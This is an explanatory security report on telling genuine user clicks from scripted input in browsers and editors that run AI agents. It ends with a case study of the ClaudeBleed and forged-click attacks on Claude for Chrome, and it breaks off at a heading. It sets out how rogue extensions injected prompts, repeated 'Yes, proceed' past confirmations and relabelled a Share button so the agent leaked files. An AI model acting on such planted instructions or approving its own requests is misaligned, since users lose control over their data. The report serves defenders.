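# Telling a Real User Gesture from a Scripted One in Browsers and Code Editors That Run AI Agents

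## How a click reaches a program, and what would make it real

Web browsers and code editors treat a click or keystroke as a sign of permission. A browser lets a website open a pop-up window because the visitor has just clicked something, and an editor runs a command because somebody pressed the Allow button. A click, tap or keystroke that a person physically makes is a user gesture. Clicks and keystrokes that software produces are scripted input, whether or not a person asked for them. The two can look the same by the time they reach the program that acts on them. This problem existed before AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read the screen and choose the next action. Agents make it worse because many of them produce input in the same browser or editor where their users give permission.

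Suppose a user asks an agent in her browser to prepare her tax return. Halfway through, the agent proposes to send a file of bank statements to an outside address, and an approval prompt appears, a box with two buttons, Allow and Deny. A moment later something presses Allow. A runtime monitor (software that watches a running agent and allows, blocks or records its actions) has to determine whether the file may be sent. It has a record that Allow was pressed, but it would need information about where the click started to determine whether the user pressed it.

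### From the mouse to the page

A mouse reports its movements and button presses to a driver, the system software that handles that kind of device. The driver passes them to the operating system, which finds the window under the pointer and delivers the click to it.

If that window belongs to a browser, the click has further to go, because a modern browser runs as several processes. Each process is a running program with its own memory, and the operating system keeps it apart from the others. *SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how Chrome, Firefox and Safari are built, describes the same basic division in all three. A browser process with the highest privileges manages cookies, the user's profile and the navigation bar. Renderer processes draw the pages and run the code that websites send, and they have low privileges because some of that code is assumed to be hostile.

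The browser process receives the click first. Chrome for Developers' *Input is coming to the Compositor* explains that this process has only the click's location, since the renderer handles everything inside the tab. The browser process therefore sends the renderer the event type and coordinates. The renderer uses its record of what it painted to find the element under that point, then runs the handler, the code that the page's developer attached to the button.

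The handler therefore gets a short description of a click that another process received. Keystrokes travel the same way. *Keyboard input across processes* (2009), a Chromium developer's note, explains that the browser process receives the key event and relays only its main details. By then the page engine can no longer look up whether the Control key is down, and the sandbox, the set of restrictions around the renderer, is supposed to prevent it from doing so. The newer guide describes the same arrangement for clicks. This is good security practice, since a hostile page should not be able to read the keyboard, but it also makes it hard for code inside the page to find out where a click began.

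Chrome also bundles pointer movements and delivers them just before the screen's next redraw, because a typical mouse reports about 100 times a second and a typical screen redraws 60 times. A page receives the intermediate positions only if its code requests them. Chrome passes button presses on at once.

According to Chrome for Developers, the browser process handles input for the browser's own interface, such as the address bar, while a site's renderer handles input for that site. Script in a web page therefore has no direct way to press an Allow button that the browser drew as part of its own interface, but it can reach one that is part of the page.

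### The same click in a code editor

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, runs on Electron, a framework for building desktop applications with Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. The first part of a click's route is therefore the same as in Chromium, though Electron calls the browser process the main process. Pasero (2022) explains in *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing* that the main process handles the keyboard and mouse, and that each window the user works in is a renderer.

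The editor adds a stage after that. An extension is a small program that a user installs into a browser or editor to give it new functions. VS Code runs a window's extensions in a process of their own, the extension host, and Visual Studio Code's *Extension Host* lists "Modifying the UI" among the things this separation prevents. An extension cannot simply repaint the window that holds the Allow button. (What it can do by other means is a matter of the extension host's permissions.)

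If the agent is an extension, a press on Allow travels from the main process to the renderer, and from there to the extension host as a message. Pasero's team gave the renderer and extension host a direct channel, deliberately bypassing the main process, because a busy main process makes the whole interface sluggish. This is awkward for a monitor, because the extension host acts on the approval message without receiving the mouse input behind it, and the main process, which handled that input, takes no part in the message.

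Newer versions of the editor separate the two even further. Visual Studio Code's *Agent Host architecture* describes a dedicated process, the Agent Host, that runs agents and owns their sessions independently of any window. It can run on the user's machine or a remote one, and several clients, including a browser, can watch and control the same session. An approval may therefore come from a client on another computer, in which case a log of mouse activity on the machine running the agent would not contain the click. Some sessions still use the extension host, including those started under the older design.

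### Where software can create input

Software can insert input at almost any point along this route. In input injection, it inserts scripted input below the receiving program, so that the input arrives as a device's would.

On Windows, programs usually simulate a click by calling a system function named SendInput. Microsoft's Raymond Chen (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, calls it "just a backdoor into the same input mechanism" that keyboard and mouse drivers use. Higher levels of the system decide where the click ends up, just as they do for a real mouse. Windows gives every process an integrity level, a rank of trust, and according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, a program may inject input only into programs of equal or lower rank. This protects an administrator's tool from an ordinary program but does little for a browser, which typically runs at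 the same level as the user's other applications.

Windows tracks injected input, and a monitor can check for it. A program that listens to mouse events at a low level receives a flag that shows whether software injected the event, and a second flag, described in Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, that shows whether the injection came from a process of lower integrity. A program can also check the origin of an input message, which Microsoft classifies as hardware, injected, system or unidentified. But "hardware" also covers input from any program with the UIAccess attribute, a declaration meant for accessibility tools, so that value doesn't prove that the input came from a physical device.

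The Linux kernel documentation's *uinput module* describes how software can generate input at a lower level. A program with the necessary access can create a virtual keyboard or mouse, and the kernel delivers its events to other software as it would those of a physical device. The program also chooses the virtual device's name and identifiers, so a familiar brand name doesn't prove that a device is physical.

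Browsers also accept input through the debugging interface that developers use to test pages. React Native's copy of the Chrome protocol reference includes a command that dispatches a mouse event to a page. Chromium internally marks such events as "from debugger". Code inside the browser can use this mark, but the standard mouse event that a page receives has no field for it.

| Layer | What can create input there | Can software further along still tell? |
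|---|---|---|
| Physical device | A gadget that presents itself as a keyboard or mouse | Generally not; the computer receives normal device reports |
| Driver level (Linux) | A program with access to uinput | Not reliably from the event; a monitor can look for virtual devices on the system |
| Input stream (Windows) | A program of equal or higher integrity level than its target | Yes, if it asks Windows, but input from UIAccess programs counts as hardware |
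| Window message (Windows) | A program that sends the message straight to a window | Partly; Windows lists the device type as unavailable |
| Browser process | A program or extension attached to the debugging interface | Chromium's own code can; the page has no standard field for it |
| Page in the renderer | Script in the page, or an extension's code running there | Yes; the browser sets the event's isTrusted mark to false |
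| Message to the extension host or Agent Host | Code in the editor window, or a connected client | Only if the sender includes a record of the input; otherwise there is just a message |

The "yes" entries in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because a label at one layer is not automatically passed to the next. Windows may label a click as injected by a program, but according to Chrome's description, the browser process sends the renderer an event type and coordinates. A monitor inside the page can identify which button was clicked but cannot read the Windows label. A monitor that listens to the operating system can read it, but may be unable to identify the button.

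### Four questions inside the word "real"

Asking whether the press on Allow was real runs together four questions:

1. Did the browser generate the event, or did script make it?
2. Did a physical device produce it?
3. Did a person move the device?
4. Did that person mean to permit this action?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't require a yes to the ones before it. A user who dictates "click Allow" to her computer means to permit the action, although no mouse moved. Conversely, a user frightened into clicking by a fake warning moves the mouse herself, so the answers for the browser, the device and the person are all yes, but she never meant to send her bank statements anywhere. According to Zheng and colleagues, browser makers accept that a phishing page can persuade someone to make a particular sequence of clicks, but if the sequence is complicated or implausible enough, they classify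 the problem as an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw.

For the monitor in the example, only the user's intention matters in the end. Engineers use the other three questions as stand-ins because a computer can at least try to answer them. Each defence addresses some of the four questions. The browser's isTrusted mark concerns who generated the event, and user activation, the browser's record that a page has received qualifying input, adds little more. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware or protected software about what it observed, can provide evidence about a device without establishing who or what was operating it. Behavioural detection provides only a guess about the operator. Tying an approval to one exact action comes closest to establishing intention, but it still depends on the user having read what she approved.

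### Four sources of scripted input

If the user did not press Allow, something else did, and what a defender can do depends on what it was.

Script in the page, the code that a website sends with its text and images, is the most confined candidate. It runs in the renderer, where it can fire events at elements of its own page.

Another installed extension can do more. With the right permissions, a browser extension can run code in pages on other people's sites, including a page that shows an agent's controls. The user installed the extension for some other purpose, such as finding coupons, and probably doesn't expect it to take part in her conversation with the agent.

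Another program running under the same user account can inject input through the operating system without any support from the browser. The operating system generally treats programs that a person runs as acting for that person.

The agent itself is also built to click, and it may use any of the methods above, depending on how its developers designed it.

### What changes when an agent is at work

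Before agents, scripted input in an ordinary person's browser was unusual enough to warrant investigation. Now an agent produces it routinely at the user's request. A monitor can't block every scripted click without stopping the agent from working, but if it allows them all, the agent can approve its own proposals. The monitor therefore has to accept the agent's click on "Next page" and refuse its click on "Allow", even though the same code may have produced both.

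The agent may also share nearly everything with its user. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts web agents by where they run. Some are extensions in the user's own browser, with access to her open tabs and logged-in sites. Others start a fresh browser on her machine without her cookies or saved passwords, or run in an isolated remote environment. These last two setups separate the agent from its user, but the separation weakens as soon as she signs in on the agent's behalf, which the fresh browser and some remote services allow.

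Shared logins also make it harder to tell from logs who acted. A website identifies a visitor by the session, so when an agent clicks "Transfer" in a session that its user opened, the site's log shows the user's account. On the user's computer, a log that lists actions by process shows the browser whether the user or the agent clicked. An investigator can't use these logs to tell the two apart, and would need a separate record that the agent's developers had set up to be written at the time.

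Even an agent's own clicks may carry out an attacker's instructions. Shapira and colleagues planted instructions in material such as comments and advertisements, worded as helpful notes on the task in hand, and tested four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. The agents read the planted text and acted on it, with success rates of 80 to 100 per cent across the different attacks. Those agents dated from 2025, and the rates may not hold for current ones. One attack exploited a genuine gesture by a user who had earlier let a video-meeting site use her camera. The planted text directed an extension-based agent to join a different meeting on that site, and the old permission still applied.

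When a browser runs an agent, an attacker may only need to persuade the agent, which undercuts a general assumption in browser security. Zheng and colleagues report that browsers trust gestures in the user interface by default. They class these gestures as input that an attacker can control only to a limited extent, because an attack needs the user to take part.

### Scripted input from people who need it

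A rule that no scripted input may ever press Allow would shut out people who operate their computers through software. Someone who is blind may use a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen and can activate a button on command. Someone who cannot use a mouse may use a switch control, which steps through the choices on the screen until the user presses a physical button or makes some other small movement. Dictation software turns speech into keystrokes. Password managers, which people with and without disabilities use, fill in login forms.

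Scripted input can still be authorised, because software can create input that a person wants. Operating systems allow for this on purpose. Microsoft's page on SendInput lists accessibility applications as a use for the function, and mentions that Windows' own on-screen touch keyboard also sends its input to the system through software. The UIAccess exception exists for the same reason. Windows counts an accessibility tool's clicks as hardware input so that people who rely on the tool can still use programs that reject injected input.

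Because of this exception, a monitor cannot use the label to tell a dictated click from any other click that a UIAccess program makes. Windows honours the attribute only in digitally signed programs, which limits how many qualify, but a signature identifies the publisher, not the person using the computer. Removing the exception would make the label more accurate, but a monitor that then refused all injected input would stop people who use switch controls from answering their own approval prompts.

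## The browser's own test: trusted events and user activation

The first of the four questions about the press on Allow is whether the browser or a script generated the event. Any event handler can check this by reading the event's isTrusted property, which is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script did. Browsers also check their record of user activation before they let a page open a pop-up window. Browser makers built both mechanisms to deal with badly behaved pages, years before agents arrived.

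### What sets isTrusted

A script in a page can create a mouse event. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft standard for these events (W3C, 2024) lists the details the script can set: the position on the screen and in the window, the mouse button, modifier keys such as Shift, and the element the pointer has just left. A scripted click can match a real one in all of these details, but the list does not include isTrusted.

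The browser sets an event's `isTrusted` property based on how the event was created. When a script initialises an event, the browser sets `isTrusted` to false. The source code of Servo, an open-source browser engine, includes this step and cites the DOM Standard, which defines how events work in a page.

The script must then send its event to a button with a function named dispatchEvent, which also clears the mark. If a script saves a real click on "Next page" and replays it on "Allow", the replayed event is therefore marked false and can't pass as a real click. Dumez (2020), in *dispatchEvent() should not clear the event's isTrusted flag when it returns early*, reported a corner case in WebKit, Safari's engine, where the function cleared the mark even though it had stopped before sending the event.

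If the browser itself fires the event, isTrusted is normally true. The DOM wording that annevk, in *Redesign fire an event and target override*, discussed in 2016 defined firing an event as creating one with isTrusted set to true and dispatching it. (The user name belongs to Anne van Kesteren, the standard's editor.)

The button's handler runs whether or not the event is trusted, so the developer has to check isTrusted. Van Kesteren (2021) suggested a feature that would let handlers filter events by this property, and thought that forbidding scripts to dispatch events would be too drastic. He recalled that an earlier discussion had treated isTrusted as a legacy feature. Leaving out the check can be harmful in an agent extension, as the case of Claude for Chrome shows.

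### Trusted events that nobody clicked

When Chrome's developers added isTrusted, Buchanan's *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2015) described the property as true for events generated by a user action. They added it for Password Alert, a Google extension that warns people who type their password into the wrong site. The extension had to distinguish the user's events from those created by the page's own script. Agent extensions must make much the same distinction today, but isTrusted is a weaker check than Buchanan's definition implies.

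Van Kesteren (2016) concluded that basically any event the browser dispatches is trusted, including the events that arrive when one script sends a message to another. The notable exception is click(), a function that scripts use to make an element act as if someone had clicked it. The browser dispatches that event too, but marks it as untrusted. Van Kesteren could find no simple rule that explains which events are trusted.

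The exception comes from pop-up blocking. In 2014 a developer complained in W3C's bug tracker that isTrusted was false for events from click() and dispatchEvent but true for events triggered by other script calls, such as focus(), which selects a field for typing. Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML Standard, replied that "Click is not trusted so that it can't open popups", and said he was not sure the other events mattered in practice. According to the same developer, Internet Explorer 11 set isTrusted to true even for events from click().

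For a click, an `isTrusted` value of false is good evidence that a script produced the event. A value of true means only that the event came through the browser's own input handling, whatever caused the input.

### How a page becomes active

Browsers use trusted events in a mechanism called user activation. WHATWG, the group through which browser makers maintain the HTML Standard, defines it in the standard's *User interaction* chapter. According to the chapter, user activation is meant to prevent abuse of functions that could annoy users, such as opening pop-ups or vibrating phones.

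Only some trusted events count. WHATWG (2024) lists five:

- keydown, the press of a key, unless it is Esc or a shortcut that the browser reserves for itself
- mousedown, the press of a mouse button
- pointerdown, a newer event for the same press, if the pointer is a mouse
- pointerup, the lifting of a finger or pen
- touchend, the end of a touch

The click event itself is not on the list. A click consists of a press and a release, and the browser registers user activation at the press for a mouse but at the release for a finger, presumably because a finger touching the screen may be about to scroll. MDN's *Sticky activation*, from a reference site for web developers, adds that moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not count, since people do both without necessarily meaning to interact with the page.

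Chrome adopted this model in version 72. Its design document, *user activation v2*, calls "user gesture" a misleading name for the state because a swipe is a gesture but typically doesn't activate a page. A page can also become active without any gesture.

Browsers may also accept input that isn't on the list. In July 2026, Randell Jesup proposed adding gamepad presses to the standards. He pointed out that Chromium already counts them as user activation, using the same internal call as for the mouse and keyboard.

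For each window, meaning the page in a tab or any page embedded in it, the browser stores the time of the last activation, *t*. The browser derives two yes-or-no states from *t*. Its expiry period is written *D*.

- **Sticky activation** holds when the present time is at or after *t*. It records that the page has received qualifying input at least once.
- **Transient activation** holds when the present time is at or after *t* and before *t* + *D*. It records that the page received such input recently.

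Before any input arrives, *t* is plus infinity. The current time is earlier than *t*, so sticky and transient activation are both false. When a function uses up the activation, the browser sets *t* to minus infinity. The current time is later than *t*, so sticky activation stays true, but *t* + *D* is also minus infinity, so transient activation becomes false. The next qualifying press sets *t* to the current time, and both are then true.

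A page can read both states, but not *t* or *D*. In MDN's examples, a page checks for transient activation before it asks to play media, and for sticky activation before it starts an animation.

Functions differ in the kind of activation they require. Some need only sticky activation, so they stay available after the first press. Others need transient activation but don't consume it, so a script can call them repeatedly until it expires. The strictest functions need transient activation and consume it. Opening a new window consumes it, according to MDN's *Transient activation*, and so does calling navigator.share(), which passes content such as a picture to another application. In the example in WebKit's *The User Activation API*, a script that shares something and then tries to open a window can't open it, because sharing has consumed the activation.

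The standard defines a separate record for functions that affect the browsing history. A page that overused them could make it hard to leave with the Back button. These functions need a new press after each use, but the press doesn't expire.

### One click and several requests

Each browser chooses its own expiry period. WHATWG expects it to be at most a few seconds, so that the user might connect the pop-up with the click. Rousso (2022) proposed five seconds for WebKit in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, to bring it closer to other browsers, and WebKit's developers made the change. Firefox reads its period from an internal setting, and Mozilla's *User activation test* looks up that setting and adds a second to get a safe waiting time.

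With a period of five seconds, a visit might go as follows.

| Time | What happens | Stored time *t* afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The user clicks somewhere on the page | 0 s | Both states become true |
| 1 s | A script asks for a pop-up | Minus infinity | Allowed, and the request consumes the activation |
| 2 s | A script asks for a second pop-up | Minus infinity | Refused, although five seconds have not passed |
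| 10 s | The user clicks again | 10 s | Both states are true again |
| 16 s | A script asks for a pop-up | 10 s | Refused, because the activation expired at 15 s |

Sticky activation stays true from the first click onwards. In a browser with a ten-second transient activation period, the last request would have succeeded, because the activation would have lasted until the 20-second mark.

The pop-up at 1 second may be unrelated to the click. The activation belongs to the window, and any script running there can use it, including one that the site's owner added from an advertising company, so a user who clicks "Next page" may get an advertisement. Makers of pop-up blockers can tolerate this because the damage is one unwanted window, but it would be a poor way to authorise sending somebody's bank statements.

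The rule can also block a pop-up that the user wanted. If a page is slow to process a click, it may request the pop-up too late, and the browser then refuses to open it. This is more likely on a slow computer. The browser engineer Eric (2020), in *browser basics user gestures*, calls the arrangement a "weak protection" that can both grant a privilege by mistake and block an action unexpectedly.

### How activation spreads between frames

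Many pages contain frames, which are other pages embedded in them. Take a newspaper article with two: a comments section from the newspaper's own address and an advertisement from another company's. When the browser receives a qualifying press, it activates three groups of windows before it delivers the event:

1. the window that received the press
2. every window that contains it, whichever site they come from
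3. the windows embedded within it, at any depth, that have the same origin, which roughly means the same web address up to the first slash

A press on the article therefore activates the article and the comments but not the advertisement. A press inside the advertisement activates the advertisement and the article around it, but not the comments, which sit beside it. This means the newspaper may open a pop-up because the reader clicked on an advertisement.

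Consumption affects more frames than activation does. If any one of the three frames opens a window, the browser ends transient activation in all of them. WHATWG designed it this way because a malicious site could otherwise nest many frames and use a single click to open a pop-up from each. Frames that have never received activation keep their timestamp of plus infinity, so consumption doesn't accidentally give them sticky activation.

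If the user leaves a page and the browser keeps that page in memory, the page still has sticky activation when the user returns. Transient activation still expires at its original deadline.

### Automated clicks

Unlike a script inside a page, a program that controls the browser from outside can produce a click that the browser accepts as a user gesture. Browser makers allow this for testing, because a developer who wants to check automatically that a "Share" button works needs such a click.

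WebDriver, the standard protocol for this kind of control, is a W3C Recommendation, which means W3C considers it a finished standard. Mozilla says the Firefox code that handles WebDriver's clicks and keystrokes provides "virtualized device input to the web browser".

A short test in Mozilla's source code requires a testing tool's click to produce the same user activation as a person's. The test first checks that both activation states are false. The tool then clicks on the page, and the test passes only if both states have become true. A person can also run the test by hand, following the page's instruction to "Click anywhere in the document". Under the HTML Standard, only trusted events on a specified list can activate a window, so the tool's click must include at least one event with isTrusted set to true.

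WHATWG defines an optional WebDriver command that reports whether a window has transient activation and clears it if so. The command returns the same result whether the press came from a person or a program.

A click sent through the DevTools Protocol, Chrome's debugging interface, can also reach the page as a trusted event, and so can input injected through the operating system. W3C's draft on mouse events assumes that the operating system supplies the mouse input.

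This behavior is intentional. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange, the developer Jim Ley argued that assistive software had to be able to produce trusted events, or browsers would limit what it could do. Zbarsky (2006) agreed, and replied that Gecko, Firefox's engine, already let native code dispatch them. The HTML Standard also encourages browsers to let people operate buttons by voice, and requires the browser to fire a click event when they do.

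The isTrusted property distinguishes events created by a page's script from events that come through the browser's input pipeline, so it treats input that a program puts into the pipeline the same as a person's input. This is good enough for blocking pop-ups, because an abusive website normally has no access to the pipeline. But agents have access, or can have it, and they act on instructions that may have come from the website.

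### Agents built into the browser

A browser maker can deliver a built-in agent's clicks by any of these routes, and the route determines what a page receives.

If the agent runs a script in the page and calls click(), the event's isTrusted property is false and the event doesn't count as user activation. A page that checks isTrusted can ignore the click. Buttons that open a window or a sharing menu would often fail too, unless the user had pressed something a moment before. An agent that can't operate such buttons is not very useful, so its developers have a practical reason to produce clicks another way.

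If the agent's click goes through the input pipeline, the page can get a trusted event and the window gains user activation. A built-in agent doesn't need the debugging interface for this, because the browser's own code can create the input. On van Kesteren's account of the rule, the event would properly count as trusted because the browser dispatched it, which is a narrower meaning of "trusted" than most people would expect.

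The standard fields don't help the page tell such a click from the user's. The mouse event describes position, buttons and keys, and the activation record has two yes-or-no values. A browser maker could add a signal that marks an agent's clicks, and sites could then treat them differently. Without one, a site has to look for other evidence, such as the pointer's movement and timing.

The browser is better placed than the page to tell an agent's click from a user's, because the browser's code creates the agent's click and can label it at that moment, as Chromium does for input from the debugger. Whether the label is still attached when the click reaches an approval prompt depends on how each product is built.

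A defender can test part of this with a page containing one button and a handler that records isTrusted and the two activation states. If the agent presses the button on a freshly loaded page and isTrusted is false, the agent probably used page script. If isTrusted is true and the page has become active, the click went through the browser's input pipeline. The same page works for agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity or anyone else, though an update can change the result. The test can't show whether the browser keeps its own label that it doesn't expose to pages.

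An agent whose clicks count as activation also undermines the time limit the rule depends on. If the agent clicks every four seconds in a browser where activation lasts five, each click renews the activation before it expires, so the page stays active for the whole task except when a function consumes the activation. A hostile page could open a pop-up after every click, or 15 a minute. WHATWG keeps the period short so that users can connect what the page does with what they have just done, but an agent's user may not be watching.

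The same weakness affects a monitor that relies on activation to judge approvals. Suppose the Allow button for the bank statements is part of a web page, and the agent has just pressed "Next page" there through the pipeline. Two seconds later, a script in the page calls click() on Allow. The window still has transient activation, so a monitor that checks only for activation accepts the approval. A monitor that checks isTrusted on the Allow event refuses it. But if the agent presses Allow through the pipeline, the event is trusted and the window has transient activation, so both checks pass. To stop the agent from approving its own request, the browser would have to label the agent's clicks when it creates them and pass that label to the code that handles Allow.

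## A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click links and fill in forms in the user's own browser, with her existing logins. In 2026 two security companies, LayerX and Manifold Security, showed that code from outside the extension could start tasks in it. Manifold used a scripted click. The browser correctly set the click's isTrusted property to false, but the extension didn't check that property.

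### ClaudeBleed

LayerX's attack, known as ClaudeBleed, didn't need a click. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from claude.ai, Anthropic's website, and one kind of message could carry a prompt, a written instruction for Claude. An extension can run a script as part of a website's page, and the script's messages then have that site's origin. LayerX built a test extension that declared no special permissions and ran a script on claude.ai, and Claude for Chrome treated the script's messages as Anthropic's own.

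The test extension got Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider and to copy source code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the test extension kept sending "Yes, proceed" until Claude went ahead, even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. Some actions stayed blocked, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX then relabelled the "Share" button as "Request feedback" on the page Claude was reading and told Claude to click it. Claude did, which shared the file outside the organisation.

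Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, pointed out in CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims* that a monitor reading only Claude's instructions and stated reasons would have found a harmless request for feedback. He called prompt-level monitoring "fundamentally insufficient" because the attacker had altered what the agent saw.

The extension had a similar flaw before. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that the extension accepted messages from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a vulnerable component, which a hostile website could load in an invisible frame and use to send Claude a prompt. Anthropic patched that flaw. In both cases the extension checked a message's origin and treated the result as proof of who had sent the message.

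### The fix in May

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same issue, and that a coming release would remove the code that accepted the messages.

Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but added an approval step in the side panel, the extension's own strip beside the page. Scripts on claude.ai can't access the panel, so LayerX's test extension could no longer give approval in the user's place. But the step applied only in the default mode, "Ask before acting". If the user had chosen "Act without asking", Claude still carried out whatever the test extension sent. LayerX also found a way to open a second panel session that skipped approvals even when the user had chosen the default mode.

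Anthropic also stopped accepting free text and limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks. LayerX could still send arbitrary instructions to version 1.0.70, so this limit probably came in one of the next two versions. The Hacker News, a security news site, lists the tasks. Three are practice exercises for new users, and three operate the websites of DoorDash (food delivery), Salesforce (customer records) and Zillow (property listings). The other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

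The limit stopped a rogue extension from writing Claude's instructions, but the extension could still choose one of the nine tasks and start it.

### How the forged click worked

Claude for Chrome runs its own script on claude.ai that listens for clicks on a particular button, which carries the name of a task. When a click arrives, the script checks that the task is one of the nine and sends a message to the rest of the extension, which opens the side panel with the matching prompt.

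The design error was treating any click on that button as the user's request. The script checked which task the button named but did not check isTrusted. Another extension that can run a script on claude.ai can create the button, give it the name of the Gmail task and fire a click at it. Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code entered in the browser's developer console on claude.ai. The panel opened even though the log showed isTrusted as false.

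The page was the best place to catch the forged click. The message that opens the panel includes the task's name, but the panel has no evidence of how the task began unless the script adds a record of the click. The forged click failed the first of the four questions about a real click, which is the easiest one for a program to check.

### What the click could and could not do

The forged click started a task. In the default mode, Claude could not read any mail until the user clicked an approval box. Only "Act without asking" removed that step. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 (High) in the default mode and 9.6 (Critical) in "Act without asking" on CVSS, a standard ten-point severity scale for software flaws. Manifold got the same result with three of Anthropic's models, Opus, Sonnet and Fable, as expected for a fault in the extension.

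Starting the Gmail task would not by itself give the rogue extension the user's mail. LayerX's test extension could not read the side panel and had to judge its success by effects such as sent emails. But a forged click would let an attacker choose when Claude reads text that strangers can write, such as an email or a comment on a shared document. That text could contain planted instructions of the kind Shapira and colleagues tested. The more serious attack would probably combine a forged click with planted instructions, and in "Act without asking" mode the user would have no approval box to stop it.

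Some news reports blurred these limits. Techlicious opened by saying that the flaws let a malicious extension trick Claude into handing over Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar data, but in the default mode that could happen only if the user approved the task. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) presented Manifold's finding as part of ClaudeBleed, so its list of dangers included sending emails and copying private code, which LayerX had done with free-text prompts. The forged approvals were also LayerX's work. Its test extension answered "Yes, proceed" in the user's place, while Manifold's script forged the request to start a task but didn't press the approval button. The Romanian site Playtech reported this correctly in *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*.

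Manifold also reported a weakness that an outsider could not exploit directly. The side panel read its permission mode from its own address, and one setting there made it start without approval checks. A red banner warned the user only after the session had started. According to The Hacker News, only the extension could build such an address in the version current in July. If a later bug let other code set the address, the forged-click attack could run without the approval box. Manifold recommended that the panel always start in the mode that requires approval.

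### Why Anthropic closed the reports

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, against version 1.0.72. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both.

It closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second report as informative, meaning that no fix was needed. It argued that the extension sets the no-approval mode only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

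The first reason would be fair if the complete fix stopped the extension from relying on anything that happens on claude.ai, since that would deal with both the messages and the click. But Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, and on 7 July Manifold found that the click-handling code in version 1.0.80 was identical to the code it had reported. The Hacker News unpacked the same version, checked all 90 of its script files and confirmed both weaknesses. As of 14 July, it had found no patch or advisory, and Anthropic had not responded publicly to Manifold's findings. Outsiders couldn't tell whether "resolved" meant that a repair was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

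Anthropic's second reason is stronger. It correctly describes how the extension worked at the time, and Manifold had no way to reach the setting from outside. But LayerX had opened a no-approval session from outside only weeks earlier, so there is good reason not to rely on the setting staying out of reach.

### What the one-line fix would stop

According to TechRadar, Sharma told reporters that the fix needed one more line of code, to check isTrusted before starting the task. That line would stop some but not all of the four sources of scripted input, because isTrusted shows only whether the browser or a script generated an event.

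It would stop script in the page, whether the code is Anthropic's own or got in through a bug in the site.

It would also stop most other extensions, including one that used Manifold's method. An extension with access to Chrome's debugging interface is an exception, because its clicks can reach the page as trusted events. Google can't easily remove that interface, since ordinary business software depends on it. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Google rolls back strict Chrome 155 extension restrictions following feedback* that Google withdrew a new policy after it broke companies' extensions that use the interface.

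Another program on the computer could get past the check by injecting input through the operating system while the button is on the screen. But a program running under the user's account can often reach her files without Claude, so it's reasonable to leave this case to other defences.

If the agent's own clicks went through the browser's input pipeline, they would also pass the check, and malicious text on a page could then cause Claude to start one of the nine tasks without a click from the user.

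The check would also accept a click that the user was tricked into making. A rogue extension that can alter claude.ai could disguise the task button as something else. The user's click would be trusted and physically real, but she would not have meant to start the task. LayerX's relabelled button deceived Claude in this way, and a similar one could deceive a person.

The extra line would stop some people from using this button, because they control web pages through an extension that turns speech or key presses into scripted clicks. They could still ask Claude for the same task in the side panel, so the inconvenience seems minor compared with an attack that takes six lines of code.

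### Checking who sent a message

The one-line fix would not have prevented ClaudeBleed. It checks isTrusted, a property of events in a page, but LayerX's test extension sent its prompt as a message, so the check would never have run.

Checking the sender of each message would not have stopped the forged click either. The message that opened the side panel came from a legitimate sender, Claude for Chrome's own script, which had accepted the forged click. The extension needs to check both the click and the sender, because an attacker can use whichever route is left unchecked.

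The sender check is the harder one to build. The extension can read a message's origin, but another extension's script running as part of the page has the same origin as Anthropic's code. LayerX suggested accepting messages only from named extensions. This would shut out claude.ai, so Anthropic would have to move its start buttons to a place that other scripts can't reach, such as the side panel. LayerX also suggested that the page prove its identity with a signed token. But if Anthropic's code in the page can use the token, a hostile script in the same page may be able to use it too, and LayerX's brief proposal doesn't address this. LayerX's remaining suggestion was to tie each approval to one action, so a general "Yes, proceed" would no longer be enough.

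### Claude as a confused deputy

LayerX described Claude for Chrome as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. The rogue extension has no access to Gmail, but Claude does, because the user is signed in and has given Claude control of the browser. If the extension can get Claude to open Gmail, it has used the user's authority without her permission.

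This makes the attack hard to detect from permissions alone. Chrome keeps extensions apart by limiting what each may do, and in Manifold's attack neither extension exceeds its limits. The rogue extension is allowed to change the page, and Claude is allowed to read the mailbox. A runtime monitor that compares each action with the permissions of the program performing it would find no violation. It would also need a record of who asked for the action, but the forged click would make that record wrongly identify the user.

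A developer can limit what the deputy will do on request, or verify who is making the request. Anthropic's list of nine tasks limited what could be requested but, as Malwarebytes pointed out, not who could make the request. The approval box helps with verification because it shows the request to the user whose authority Claude is about to use. If Claude asks to read her mail when she has requested nothing, she can at least refuse.

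In *ThisBash Escape*, a November 2026 report on Claude Dispatch, Weizman argued that the same confusion can extend beyond the browser. Dispatch lets users send work to an agent on a desktop computer, but a logged-in web session does not by itself show that the user authorised a command on the machine.

### Automatic approval since August

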